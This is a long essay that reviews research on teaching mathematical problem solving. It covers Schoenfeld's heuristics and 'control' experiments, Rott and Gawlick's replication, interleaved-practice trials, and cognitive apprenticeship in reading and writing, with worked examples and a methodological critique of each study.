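The heuristics students got more than an explanation of five strategies. They practised one strategy per session, whereas the practice-only students got the problems in a mixed order. Schoenfeld mixed them deliberately, to see whether students would pick up the strategies anyway, but a method is easier to notice when several problems in a row use it. During the second test, the heuristics students also had the list of strategies in view and were regularly reminded to look at it, so they didn't have to remember the strategies. They also knew that the experiment was meant to show that the strategies would help them, which may have affected how hard they tried.

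So the whole package probably helped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. The list may have mattered a lot. H2 found his strategy by going through the options in turn, which worked because Schoenfeld had chosen the problems to fit the list. On an ordinary unfamiliar problem, the right strategy may not be among the five a student knows.

Both groups were interrupted, so apart from the reminder about the list, the interruptions can't explain why the heuristics students improved more. But no group took the second test without interruptions, so only the transcripts support Schoenfeld's claim that the heuristics students would have solved fewer problems if they hadn't been interrupted. Much of his case for teaching "when" depends on that claim. The transcripts are quite persuasive, since H3 changed course as soon as the experimenter stopped her, but she might have looked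 at the list a few minutes later anyway.

Rott and Gawlick quote Schoenfeld's later explanation that he interrupted students because bad control could have "washed out" any benefit from learning the heuristics. He wanted to know whether students could use the strategies if they had the opportunity. That is a sensible first test, but it is a lower standard than using the strategies without prompting.

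Rott and Gawlick also consider seven students too few to judge the effect of the list and the notes. They point out that Schoenfeld had no group that took both tests without any practice in between, so he couldn't tell whether the tests were equally hard. If the second test was harder, the practice-only students could have learned something and still shown no improvement. They also object that he measured the use of heuristics only indirectly, by counting solved problems. This is a fair criticism of the scores, but the transcripts show directly which strategies students tried.

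### A modified version with 28 student teachers

Rott and Gawlick ran their own version of the experiment in late 2009, with students at the University of Hannover who were training to teach mathematics. Two groups practised the same 15 problems over three weekly sessions and received model solutions. The heuristics group also got a list of five strategies and notes in the margins of the solutions. This time both groups had the problems in the same order, and nobody interrupted the second test. A third group, from a different course, took only the two tests.

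They kept drawing diagrams and using fewer variables from Schoenfeld's list, but replaced induction, contradiction and setting subgoals with considering special cases, working backwards and dropping a condition. They thought induction and contradiction applied to too narrow a range of problems, and that setting subgoals was too general.

They also scored the tests by giving a point for each useful step instead of counting solved problems. The maximum was 43 points on the first test and 40 on the second, but nobody scored high enough for the difference to matter.

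| Group | Students | First test | Second test | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics and practice | 9 | 12.83 | 16.72 | +3.89 |
| Practice only | 10 | 11.45 | 11.05 | −0.40 |
| Tests only | 9 | 16.00 | 12.06 | −3.94 |

The heuristics group improved significantly more than the practice-only group (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test). Both groups had the same problem order and no interruptions, so neither factor can explain the difference. This makes it more likely that explicit teaching also accounted for at least part of the difference in Schoenfeld's experiment.

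The fall in the tests-only group's score suggests that the second test was harder, as Rott and Gawlick conclude. If so, the practice-only students may have learned something even though their score hardly changed. Rott and Gawlick also call the difference between these two groups statistically significant, but a simple t-test on their published averages and spreads doesn't support this. The tests-only group also scored highest on the first test, and a group that happens to do unusually well once will tend to do worse the next time.

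This is still a small study, and some students dropped out. Rott and Gawlick had matched the students in the two practice groups by their first scores, but only five pairs remained at the end, so they compared everyone who was left.

The result is also less impressive because the test gave points for partial progress. One problem, Pólya's square inside a triangle, was worth nine points. A student could get one point for sketching the finished figure and another for planning to draw a square with only some of its corners in place. The students taught heuristics had just learned to take these steps, so their scores could rise without their finishing any more problems. Rott and Gawlick wanted to capture this kind of progress, and they count each point as evidence of heuristic work. They estimate that the improvement of about four points equals half a problem to one problem, compared with about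 two problems in Schoenfeld's experiment.

The heuristics group improved without anyone prompting them to stop and reconsider, so students can apparently get some benefit from explicit teaching without such prompts. Rott and Gawlick also changed most of the strategies, shortened the training and let students divide 90 minutes between the five problems as they liked, so the missing prompts may not be why the improvement was smaller.

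## Why is knowing a heuristic not enough to use it at the right moment?

In the 1979 experiment, some students had the right strategy on a list in front of them and ignored it until the experimenter interrupted. Schoenfeld came to think this was partly due to how Pólya described strategies. In his 1992 review, he calls Pólya's accounts "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A mathematician who reads "consider special cases" recognises something she has done hundreds of times. A novice learns from the same words that special cases can help, but not which ones to look at or when.

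### Why AI researchers admired Pólya and didn't build on him

Programmers met this difficulty early, because a computer can't follow advice that leaves out the details. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, knew Pólya's ideas firsthand. Pólya taught him when he was studying physics at Stanford, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024).

In a chapter that Schoenfeld quotes at length, Newell sums up the attitude of AI researchers as "Polya revered and Polya ignored". They credited Pólya with making heuristic a serious subject again, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that everyone should know Pólya's work. But Newell says nobody in AI had seriously built on it, because they found it too informal. He cites Earl Hunt, who thought reasoning by analogy could be very powerful but complained that Pólya gave "ad hoc examples but no general rules".

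Pólya's analogy between the tetrahedron and the triangle shows what Hunt was missing. Once somebody suggests the triangle, anyone can see why it helps. But a programmer writing a rule to find the triangle would have to specify which features of a shape matter, such as symmetry or number of faces, and the right choice depends on the problem.

A student working alone lacks the same details, though she can fill in some of them from experience. Schoenfeld's early studies of heuristics took their standard of detail from AI. He wanted to describe each strategy closely enough for someone who didn't already know it to carry it out. *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education* (Schoenfeld, 1982) lists AI researchers among the newcomers to a field that had changed greatly in ten years.

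### Three problems that need different special cases

Schoenfeld's best demonstration uses three problems that a solver can approach through special cases. One is to find a formula for the sum

1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n + 1)!

where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The special cases that help are n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sums are 1/2, 5/6, 23/24 and 119/120, which fall short of 1 by 1/2!, 1/3!, 1/4! and 1/5!. This suggests that the answer is 1 − 1/(n + 1)!. Induction confirms it, and so does a shorter argument. Each term k/(k + 1)! equals 1/k! − 1/(k + 1)!, so the sum is

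(1/1! − 1/2!) + (1/2! − 1/3!) + … + (1/n! − 1/(n + 1)!)

and everything cancels except the first 1 and the last 1/(n + 1)!.

Another problem is about polynomials, which are expressions such as 6x³ + 23x² − 6x − 8. The roots of a polynomial are the values of x that make it zero. Reversing the order of the coefficients gives −8x³ − 6x² + 23x + 6. How do the new roots relate to the old ones?

Here Schoenfeld recommends polynomials that are easy to factor. This one is (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2), so its roots are −1/2, −4 and 2/3. The reversed polynomial is (x + 2)(4x + 1)(3 − 2x), with roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2. Each new root is 1 divided by an old one.

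To prove this for any polynomial P(x) whose highest power is xⁿ, notice that the reversed polynomial is xⁿP(1/x), because multiplying by xⁿ turns the powers round. If r is a root of P, putting x = 1/r into the reversed polynomial gives P(r)/rⁿ, which is zero. (This assumes that r isn't zero, since zero has no reciprocal.)

The remaining problem starts with any two numbers, a₀ and a₁. Each later term is the average of the two before it. Do the terms approach a limit, and if so, what is it?

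This time it helps to start from 0 and 1. The sequence goes 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16, and so on. On a number line, each step is half as long as the last and goes in the opposite direction, so the limit is

1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … = 2/3

The sequence therefore converges to the point two thirds of the way from the first number to the second. Changing the starting numbers only shifts and stretches the sequence, so the general limit is a₀ + ⅔(a₁ − a₀), or (a₀ + 2a₁)/3. A student who kept the letters would find the same pattern in expressions such as (3a₀ + 5a₁)/8, where it is much harder to see.

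A student who has learned one of these methods can't count on it for the other problems. The factorial sum, for instance, has no starting values to set to 0 and 1. Schoenfeld warns that trying n = 1, 2, 3 on the polynomials can lead to "a wild goose chase". This warning is slightly too strong, because n = 1 does reveal the answer to anyone who looks carefully. The root of a₀ + a₁x is −a₀/a₁, and the root of a₁ + a₀x is −a₁/a₀. But a student who misses this will move on to the quadratic formula, where the relationship is harder to spot, and then to cubics, where it is harder still.

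Schoenfeld turns the vague advice about special cases into three separate strategies, each with its own cue:

| Cue | Special cases to try |
|---|---|
| The problem contains a whole number n that can vary | n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, looking for a pattern |
| The problem asks about the roots of polynomials | Polynomials that are easy to factor |
| A rule builds each term of a sequence from earlier terms | Starting values of 0 and 1, if this loses no generality |

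He reports signs that students can learn strategies described in this much detail, but some cues are still easy to miss. For example, a student who has to add up the first 97 odd numbers won't see a letter n in the problem. She has to notice that 97 could have been any number, then try the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers, which are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The pattern suggests that the answer is 97², or 9,409.

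### Why more detail makes choosing harder

Schoenfeld thought one could find a dozen more versions of "special cases", and that almost all of Pólya's strategies had many versions too. His 2013 essay describes each of Pólya's names as a label for a family of strategies. A teacher can teach the main members of a family one at a time, so Schoenfeld no longer saw a theoretical obstacle to teaching Pólya's heuristics. The practical work of identifying the members and designing lessons for them remained.

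That work leaves the student with too many strategies to try one by one. Schoenfeld's 1992 review names seven of Pólya's strategies, including analogy and working backwards. If each has a dozen versions, the student has 84 to try, which would take seven hours at five minutes each. One student in the 1979 experiment found the right strategy by going down the list in order, but that list had only five entries.

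Schoenfeld gives his classes Pólya's problem of fitting a square inside a triangle and asks them for an easier related problem. Students usually begin by making the triangle equilateral, right-angled or isosceles. Others suggest fitting a circle into the original triangle, and occasionally someone wants to start with a square and put a triangle around it. They could also ask for a rectangle instead of a square, or do as Pólya did and require only three of the square's corners to touch the triangle.

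Most of these suggestions fail to produce a construction. Schoenfeld's classes have never been able to generalise from a special triangle or use the circle. The rectangles do prove that a suitable square exists, because a short, wide rectangle that gradually becomes tall and thin must be square at some point. However, the classes haven't worked out how to construct the square from this proof.

Pólya's version with three corners works. So does putting a triangle around a square, a solution Schoenfeld learned from his students. The student can draw any square, extend its base in both directions, and draw lines through the top corners parallel to the other two sides of the given triangle. This produces a triangle of the right shape with a square inside it, which the student then scales to the right size. A beginner has no obvious way to know in advance which of the seven suggestions will work.

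People with more experience often avoid this search because they recognise the type of problem. Schoenfeld describes a study by Hinsley, Hayes and Simon (1977) in which the experimenters read out only the first few words of a problem. After hearing "a river steamer", one person correctly expected a question about travelling upstream and downstream.

But mathematicians also work on problems they don't recognise, and they still need strategies for those. Schoenfeld was wary of teaching recognition as a set of rules for matching features to procedures. Students who don't understand why a procedure works can look competent for a while, then make mistakes or forget it.

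Schoenfeld thinks mathematicians probably learned the cues for when to use a heuristic by meeting similar problems many times, usually without anyone naming the method. Researchers have tried to teach this recognition more directly, mostly with methods more routine than Pólya's.

### A strategy for choosing integration techniques

Calculus students learn several techniques for integration, which means finding a function from its rate of change. They may be able to use each technique when they know which one to use, but still struggle to choose one in an exam. In 1978 Schoenfeld published a study of a strategy for making this choice. Students who follow it look for a simple substitution first, then try integration by parts or partial fractions, and leave complicated trigonometric substitutions until last.

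Trying methods in the right order can save a lot of work. For example, a student asked to integrate x/(x² − 9) might notice that the derivative of x² − 9 is 2x, which is twice the numerator. She can then substitute u = x² − 9 and get ½ ln|x² − 9| in a couple of lines. With partial fractions, she would first have to rewrite the expression as ½/(x − 3) + ½/(x + 3). The trigonometric substitution x = 3 sec θ also works, but takes even longer. All three methods are mathematically valid, but the slower ones use up time and leave more room for errors.

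Schoenfeld recalls that the strategy was effective, so he built a similar one for choosing among heuristics. He was never happy with that one, which seemed too mechanical. He showed it to his students but instead emphasised the general advice to try simple, relevant methods before spending time on complicated ones.

Unsurprisingly, the approach suited integration better. A calculus student has a short list of techniques and can often tell within a minute or two whether a substitution is helping. She can also be fairly sure that something on the list will solve a textbook integral. Someone looking for an easier related problem has none of these advantages. If an attempt fails, she may have picked the wrong heuristic, picked the wrong version of the right one, or stopped too soon.

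### How novices and experts sort problems

Students can't respond to a cue unless they notice it, and problems that look alike may need different methods. Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess (2014), in *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice Is Not Limited to Superficially Similar Kinds of Problems*, illustrate this with a bug that flies 48 metres east and then 14 metres north. By Pythagoras' theorem, it ends up √(48² + 14²) = 50 metres from where it started. If it flies 14 metres west instead of north, the answer is 48 − 14 = 34 metres. Finding the distance between the points (1, 1) and (5, 4) looks like a different kind of problem, but it also needs Pythagoras' theorem.

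In 1982, Schoenfeld and Herrmann studied what people notice in mathematics problems by asking them to group similar ones. Novices grouped problems by the words and objects in them, which would put the two bugs together, while experts looked at the principle or method needed to solve them. After an intensive month-long course in mathematical problem solving, the novices sorted the problems again and grouped them more like the experts had.

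The before-and-after comparison is valuable because experts and novices differ in much more than training. The experts may have had more aptitude for mathematics to begin with, but a difference in aptitude can't explain why the same students sorted the problems differently a month later.

*Expertise in Problem Solving* similarly reports that physics novices respond to surface features and tend not to know when to use certain physics knowledge. However, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer warn in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to replicate the best-known physics sorting study often fail because the results depend heavily on which problems people sort. The same could be true in mathematics, so a course might not produce the same shift with a different set of problems.

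A student may also see that two problems are alike without being able to solve either. The experts could sort problems by method because they knew which methods the problems needed. If nobody has a method for a new problem, people can only guess which familiar problems it resembles.

### Mixing up practice problems

Textbooks give students little practice in choosing a method. Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, report that in most mathematics textbooks, students can solve the majority of problems with the strategy they used on the previous one. Schoenfeld had made a related complaint that textbooks typically introduce a heuristic, such as looking for patterns, set exercises on it and then test students on it. He thought this turned heuristics into "mere algorithms", since the students already knew what to do.

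The simplest remedy is to mix the problems, so that consecutive ones need different methods. This is called interleaved practice, and grouping problems by method is called blocked practice. Rohrer and colleagues compared the two in a 2014 experiment with 140 seventh-graders in eight classes at a Florida school.

The students learned to solve equations such as 3(x + 1) = x + 17, answer word problems using proportions, draw graphs of straight lines, and find the slope of a line. Hardly any could do these things beforehand. Over nine weeks, every student practised the same 12 problems of each kind, along with problems on other topics. The first four of each kind came together. The remaining eight either followed in the same assignment (blocked practice) or came a few at a time in later assignments (mixed practice). Half the classes had mixed practice on equations and proportions and blocked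 practice on graphs and slopes, and the other half had the reverse.

Two weeks after the last assignment, the students took an unannounced test. They scored 72% on material they had practised in mixed order and 38% on material they had practised in blocks. The difference was slightly over one standard deviation, which is very large for a classroom experiment that changed only the order of the problems.

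This result doesn't show that the students got better at choosing a method, because mixing also spreads practice over a longer period, which usually helps people remember things. Rohrer and colleagues believe spacing contributed to the result. Chen (2021) argues that spacing and interleaving work for different reasons, so it matters which of them produced the gain.

The test also required little choice of method, because each page had three problems of the same kind. Raters examined 756 wrong answers and found only 33 with even one step from a method for a different kind of problem. In 46% of the wrong answers, students had chosen the right method but made a mistake carrying it out. In another 50%, the raters couldn't tell which method the student had used, often because the student hadn't shown any work.

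Rohrer and colleagues suggest that mixed practice helps students tell types of problems apart and also strengthens the link between each type and its method. A student who does 12 slope problems in a row can get them all right without paying attention to the word "slope". When she sees that word on a test two weeks later, it may not remind her of the method. This explanation is consistent with the results, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger link from the effect of spacing, so Rohrer and colleagues propose further tests.

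An earlier experiment by Taylor and Rohrer (2010), which Rohrer and colleagues also describe, is better evidence about choosing a method. Students learned formulas for the number of faces, corners and edges of a prism, a solid with two identical ends. If each end has 5 sides, the prism has 5 + 2 = 7 faces, 5 × 2 = 10 corners and 5 × 3 = 15 edges. Spacing was the same for both groups, but the mixed-practice group still scored much higher. Most of the blocked group's mistakes came from using a formula for the wrong feature, such as edges instead of faces. On a second test, the experimenters told students which formula to use, and both groups did almost perfectly. The blocked group could evidently use the formulas, so its main difficulty was choosing between them.

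### Larger trials

A later, much larger trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues, 2019; in print 2020), randomly assigned whole classes to mostly mixed or mostly blocked practice. The project's official record, the Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016), lists 787 seventh-graders in 54 classes. Both groups did the same problems over about four months, then a review assignment, and took an unannounced test a month later. The mixed group scored 61% and the blocked group 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the mixed group would do better than about 80% of the blocked group.

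The What Works Clearinghouse (2020), which reviews education research for the US government, judged that the trial met its standards without reservations. The trial is therefore good evidence that changing the order of the problems raised scores. But it doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of spacing, because the mixed problems were again more spread out.

A replication in more varied schools has found a much smaller effect so far. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary 2026 results for 813 sixth- and seventh-graders in 51 classes across eight school districts. The programme ran on an online platform for a full year. Four weeks after it ended, students who had mixed practice were ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. With a difference of that size, an average student in the mixed group would do better than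 about 57% of the blocked group.

Chance variation in the earlier trial doesn't easily explain such a large drop, since the trial's 95% confidence interval was 0.68 to 0.97, according to Matuschak's notes on *A randomized controlled trial of interleaved mathematics practice*. The new programme also differed in other ways, including its platform and the variety of schools, and one of the three planned groups of students is still to come. For now, the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

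### Teaching a method before mixing it with others

In Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment, the students who practised in mixed order didn't improve overall, perhaps because nobody had told them what the strategies were. In the 2014 experiment, where mixed practice did help, teachers demonstrated each method first, and all students did four problems of that kind in a row before any mixing began. The mixed order then gave students practice in choosing between methods they had already met.

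A small study with integrals also suggests that the sequence matters. In *The Effect of Delivery Method on Conceptual and Strategy Development* (Kaczmarczyk, Last and Miikkulainen, 2006), 15 volunteers who didn't know how to integrate received cards with an integral on the front and a letter on the back. The letter stood for the technique that would solve the integral, but the volunteers weren't told this. They had to find out what the integrals with the same letter had in common.

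Volunteers who studied one category at a time either guessed on the tests or put every integral in the category they had studied last. Those who studied all three categories from the start felt overwhelmed, although most began to see some differences. A third group, which started with one category and added the others in turn, developed the clearest ideas about the categories and the best ways of studying them. This evidence is weak, because each group had only five people and the conclusions were based largely on interviews, but it is consistent with the design of the 2014 experiment.

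Schoenfeld arranged his own problem-solving course in a similar way. He began with several problems that students could solve using the same specific version of a heuristic. He named the method, often once a student had come up with it, and pointed out the features that the problems shared. Over the following weeks he set fewer problems of that kind, until they were rare and students had to recognise them without warning.

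This is closer to solving unfamiliar problems than practising slopes is, because a heuristic might not work even when its cue is present. A student who sees a rule that builds each term from earlier ones has a good reason to try starting values of 0 and 1. If she finds no pattern after ten minutes, she has to decide whether to continue, and practice in recognising the cue won't help her decide. Someone asking what "reasoning about the real world" means has a harder task, because the question contains no cue as clear as a letter n or the word "slope".

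## Can students learn to monitor and redirect their own work?

Schoenfeld uses the term "control" for decisions such as whether to continue with an approach that isn't working. His 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving* names control as one of four things that determine whether someone solves a problem. The other three are what the person knows, which heuristics they can use, and what they believe about mathematics and themselves.

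### Four possible causes of failure

A problem in Schoenfeld's *Learning to Think Mathematically (or like a scientist, or a writer)* can illustrate all four. Given any triangle, the solver has to use only a ruler and compass to draw a line parallel to the base that divides the triangle into two parts of equal area.

The line cuts off a smaller triangle at the top, with the same shape as the original. If the small triangle is k times as tall as the original, it is also k times as wide, so its area is k² times the original area. Since k² has to equal one half, k is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the original triangle has height A, the line belongs A/√2 below the top corner. To construct this length, the solver can draw a square with sides of A/2, because its diagonal is A/√2.

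A student could fail to get there for very different reasons:

| Part of the framework | How it could stop a student |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | She doesn't know that a triangle of the same shape but half the height has a quarter of the area |
| Heuristics | She doesn't think of sketching the finished figure and working backwards from it |
| Control | She starts constructing lengths before working out which one she needs, and never stops to check |
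| Beliefs | She thinks that anyone who understood geometry would see the answer in five minutes, so she gives up after six |

More lessons on similar triangles would help a student who doesn't know the material, but would do little for one who gives up after six minutes.

Schoenfeld claimed that these four categories were "necessary and sufficient" for analysing an attempt. He called them necessary because anyone who ignored one might miss the real cause, and he had examples of each being the main cause. He called them sufficient because the root cause of a failure would always lie in one of the four.

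The claim that the categories are sufficient is hard to test because they are so broad. An observer can nearly always find a fact the student had forgotten or an idea she didn't try, and then has to judge how much it mattered. Schoenfeld also wrote in his 1992 review that solving unfamiliar problems is to a significant degree "a matter of luck and prior knowledge", although none of the categories includes luck.

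Schoenfeld (2012), in *How We Think*, calls the scheme a framework rather than a theory because it could explain a success or failure afterwards, but not how and why people make their choices while they work. He spent the 25 years after proposing it working on a theory that would explain those choices. In that theory, heuristics are part of a person's knowledge and monitoring is part of how they make decisions, so he didn't keep the original four divisions, though they are still a useful checklist for a teacher who wants to know why a student is stuck.

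### What the videotapes showed

Schoenfeld videotaped people working on unfamiliar problems, usually for twenty minutes. He then drew a timeline of each attempt, showing when the solver was reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying.

One of these graphs shows the two students who spent twenty minutes on the area of an equilateral triangle. They chose this approach quickly and kept to it despite clear signs that they were getting nowhere. Schoenfeld estimates that roughly 60% of the attempts in his more than one hundred videotapes of college and high school students were like this. If the students' first choice was wrong and they never reconsidered it, they were certain to fail.

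Teachers don't often see this because routine exercises hide it. In a test on quadratic equations, students already know they will need the quadratic formula, so they have no chance to choose a bad approach.

But control can fail on familiar material too. When Schoenfeld asked students to integrate x/(x² − 9), half used the quick substitution, a quarter used partial fractions, and about an eighth used a trigonometric substitution, the slowest of the three methods. His rule for avoiding this is "Never do anything difficult until you have made sure you need to!"

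For contrast, he recorded a mathematician working on the triangle problem above. The problem also had a second part, which was to decide whether one can divide the triangle into five equal areas with lines parallel to the base. The mathematician spent more than half his time making sense of the problem. After reading it, he said he didn't know exactly where to start. He then imagined the line already there, noticed that the two triangles had the same shape, and worked out which length he needed before thinking about how to construct it.

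For five equal areas, the lines have to cut off 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 of the triangle, counting from the top. The mathematician first noticed that he could keep halving areas, but this would give him only 2, 4, 8 and so on equal parts. He saw that he could cut off 1/5, because he knew how to construct √5. He had learned from the first part of the problem that multiplying the height by √2 doubles the area, so he could get from 1/5 to 2/5 and from 2/5 to 4/5. That left 3/5, which requires a height of √3/√5, or √15/5, times the original, so he could solve the whole problem if he could construct √15.

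He immediately noticed that 15 is 16 − 1, but said this didn't seem like the right approach. He worked out how to divide a line into fifths, then tried to remember some algebra from a course he hadn't taught for years. Finally he solved the problem by drawing a right triangle with a longest side of 4 and another side of 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the remaining side is √(16 − 1), or √15.

The idea that worked was one the mathematician had already rejected. Schoenfeld presents this attempt as an example of good control, and I think it is, but he was not always right about which ideas to drop. The mathematician could recover because he had kept track of what was left to do. Shortly after rejecting the idea, he said the problem was now "just constructing √15", so he knew what any new idea would have to achieve.

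Schoenfeld stresses that this man started with fewer of the relevant facts and procedures readily available than most of the students Schoenfeld recorded on the same problem. He still solved it, which the vast majority of them did not. This is good evidence that control matters, but his background probably helped as well. He half remembered the algebra of which lengths a ruler and compass can produce, so he had some reason to expect that √15 was possible. A student who had never met that theory might sensibly have given up on constructing √15.

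Good control doesn't require an orderly plan. Schoenfeld describes a study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1979), who gave people a map of a town and more errands than they could do in a day. People rarely worked steadily from a general plan down to the details. A decision about one errand often revealed a constraint on another, and they went back and changed the plan.

### Three questions in Schoenfeld's course

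One of the main goals of Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, which he taught to college students, was to improve their control. They spent about a third of class time working on problems in groups of three or four while he walked around the room. He could stop any group at any time and ask:

- What exactly are you doing?
- Why are you doing it?
- How does it help you?

The students had to say exactly what they were doing, how it fitted into a solution, and what they would do with the result. The pair with the equilateral triangle could easily have answered the first question, since they were calculating an area, but they would have got stuck on the third, perhaps after two minutes instead of twenty.

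At the start of term, students usually couldn't answer Schoenfeld's questions. Because he kept asking, they began to protect themselves by discussing the answers before he arrived. This had become a habit by the end of term, but he warns that it took most of the semester.

A group can give good answers to all three questions and still be relying on a false assumption. The third question also works only if the students know what they are trying to find. Schoenfeld's students knew this because he had set the problem.

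He also showed students videotapes of people solving problems, and solved problems aloud himself, including the false starts. When the whole class worked on a problem together, students suggested approaches and he managed the choice between them, so they could see how someone decides what to pursue and when to stop.

*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, reproduces one of these demonstrations, using the problem about polynomials with reversed coefficients. Schoenfeld starts with the formula for the roots of a quadratic, sees nothing he can generalise, and says he will give it a minute or two before trying something else. He then looks at the linear case and finds that the roots are reciprocals, but decides this isn't very interesting. He takes the result seriously only after two quadratics that he can factor show the same thing. Afterwards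 he goes back over the solution and points out the decisions that mattered.

Schoenfeld knew the answer before he began, so this was partly a performance. To let students see him work without knowing the answer, he invited them to bring difficult problems and offered to try one at the start of each class. Sometimes he floundered. The AFT article argues that students need to see this because textbooks show only the approach that worked, and a student who has never watched an expert get stuck may take her own difficulties as a sign of incompetence.

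### What changed after the course

According to Schoenfeld, after the course students stuck with their first approach regardless of progress in fewer than 20% of attempts, compared with the earlier 60%. They also solved more problems.

Schoenfeld's example is a pair who made two bad choices. Their first approach depended on an assumption they had no reason to make, and they noticed this within a few minutes. Their second led to complicated calculations that took eight and a half minutes. Then one of them said they weren't getting anything and suggested they "start all over and forget about this". They soon found a solution. Schoenfeld argues that by stopping twice they gave themselves a chance to find the right approach, but he doesn't claim that they worked like experts, since they found it quite late.

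This is a large change, but it's hard to know how much of it came from the three questions, because the same students had also spent months learning heuristics and practising on unfamiliar problems. Someone who knows several approaches will find it easier to abandon one of them.

The two percentages may also describe different people. Schoenfeld first gives 60% for his whole collection of tapes, which includes high school students, and later uses it for students who hadn't yet taken the course. He reports no matching figures for students who didn't take the course. He also taught the course and chose the problems, and the students knew what he hoped to see. By the end of term they might have stopped to reconsider on camera partly because he had been asking them to for months. That wouldn't explain why they solved more problems, but he doesn't report in his review how much they improved.

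The examples from before and after the course both involve pairs of students. This probably made monitoring easier, because one student could challenge the other, while a student working alone has to both solve the problem and challenge their own work. The review also doesn't report whether any students still worked this way a year later.

Schoenfeld fairly describes the course as an "existence proof" that the right instruction can make students better problem solvers. He says his Berkeley students could be called "the best and the brightest", although most arrived without knowing basic problem-solving strategies. A result with these students and this teacher doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary school.

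### Teaching control to seventh-graders

Lester, Garofalo and Kroll (1989) tried something similar with younger students, teaching one regular and one advanced seventh-grade class for 12 weeks. Lessons on monitoring and control took 16.1 hours, slightly more than a third of all mathematics time.

The teacher monitored students' work from outside, encouraged discussion of good habits, and demonstrated them. Before students started a problem, the teacher discussed what it meant. During the work, the teacher asked questions and gave hints when students were stuck. Students who finished had to check that the result made sense and answered the question. Afterwards the class compared solutions and related the problem to earlier ones.

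Some of the problems were routine. In one, Laura reads 19 pages of a book a day and Beth reads 4, and students had to find what page Beth is on when Laura is on page 133. (Laura has been reading for 7 days, so Beth is on page 28.) Other problems had no standard method, contained irrelevant information, or left out information the students needed. A student who calculates without thinking may not notice that a problem with missing information has no answer.

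Lester and colleagues used written tests, interviews, observations and videotapes. Schoenfeld's summary gives their conclusions but no scores, so readers can't tell from it how much the students improved. Lester and colleagues thought that students needed to attempt many types of problem, regularly and over a long period, and that the teaching worked best when the teacher organised it systematically. But the teacher found it difficult to keep up all three roles in a real classroom, especially when students were struggling with basic mathematics.

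They also doubted that small groups are always best, and said that nobody understood group work well enough. This matters because Schoenfeld's course relied on groups for much of its practice. Two classes can't settle the question, but a teacher shouldn't assume that students in groups will develop good control without someone like Schoenfeld asking them questions.

Lester and colleagues also concluded that control develops together with an understanding of the mathematics, and that teaching it works best within a particular subject. If so, practicing self-monitoring in the field where students will need it is more promising than a general course in monitoring one's own thinking. Students who learn to monitor their work in geometry also may not automatically do the same with a muddled question about AI.

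Schoenfeld called his course and the seventh-grade study "only a beginning". He noted that established researchers had taught both, with time to prepare and reflect, and he expected that getting similar results in standard classrooms would take substantial further work.

### Cognitive apprenticeship in reading and writing

Collins, Brown and Newman (1989) noticed that successful programmes in reading and writing resembled Schoenfeld's course. They called this kind of teaching cognitive apprenticeship.

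In a traditional apprenticeship, a tailor shows an apprentice how to make a garment (modelling), gives temporary help with the difficult parts (scaffolding), and gradually withdraws that help as the apprentice takes on more of the work (fading). Coaching covers everything the tailor does to oversee the apprentice, from choosing tasks to giving feedback. All four have counterparts in Schoenfeld's course. For instance, he manages the class's decisions at first and later asks students to explain their own.

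An apprentice tailor can see what the tailor is doing, but a mathematics student can't see a teacher thinking. The AFT article calls this the most important difference between the two kinds of learning. So the teacher has to think aloud, and the students do too, so the teacher knows what to correct. Apprentice tailors also practise the tasks that tailors do, whereas schools expect students to use what they learn on tasks they haven't met. The article therefore recommends varying the tasks and asking students to explain what the tasks have in common.

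Palincsar and Brown developed the reading programme, called reciprocal teaching, in 1984. A small group reads a paragraph, and one person acts as the teacher. That person asks a question about it, summarises it, clears up anything confusing, and may predict what comes next. The adult does this first and then lets students take turns, helping less as they improve. The exercise makes students check their understanding, since anyone who can't summarise a paragraph has probably not understood it.

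In a pilot study with individual poor readers, comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. Six months later these students scored 60%, and one more session brought them back to 85%. In groups of four to seven students in ordinary classrooms, scores rose from about 40% to 80% and fell only slightly over the next eight weeks.

These results are more detailed than Schoenfeld's and include a follow-up, which his don't. However, reciprocal teaching was selected for the article as a success story, and the article doesn't mention a comparison group for these scores. A paragraph also gives readers frequent chances to check themselves, while someone working on an unfamiliar problem may go an hour without one.

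Scardamalia and Bereiter had found that inexperienced writers put down one idea after another until they ran out. In the writing programme, they gave students cards with openings such as "An example of this…" or "This isn't very convincing because…" to prompt them to plan and to notice when an argument was weak or off topic. Students who had used the cards spent ten times as long planning, and they still reflected more on their work after the cards were gone. When they had unlimited time, they also wrote essays that judges rated as better thought out.

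One of the demonstrations from this programme is surprisingly close to deconfusion. A teacher has to write about whether today's rock stars are more talented than musicians of long ago, but she can't name a single modern rock star. After several false starts with the cards, a prompt to look for a point she hadn't considered leads her to ask whether "talent" in the assignment means musical ability or the ability to entertain. That distinction gives her something to write about. One demonstration can't show that students learned to do the same, but it's more relevant to deconfusion than most of the mathematics problems.

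### How beliefs make students stop too soon

Students can't redirect their work if they have already given up. Schoenfeld surveyed students in 12 high school mathematics classes. On average, they said a typical homework problem should take 2.2 minutes if they understood the material (221 students), and that they would work on a problem for 11.7 minutes before deciding it was impossible (227 students).

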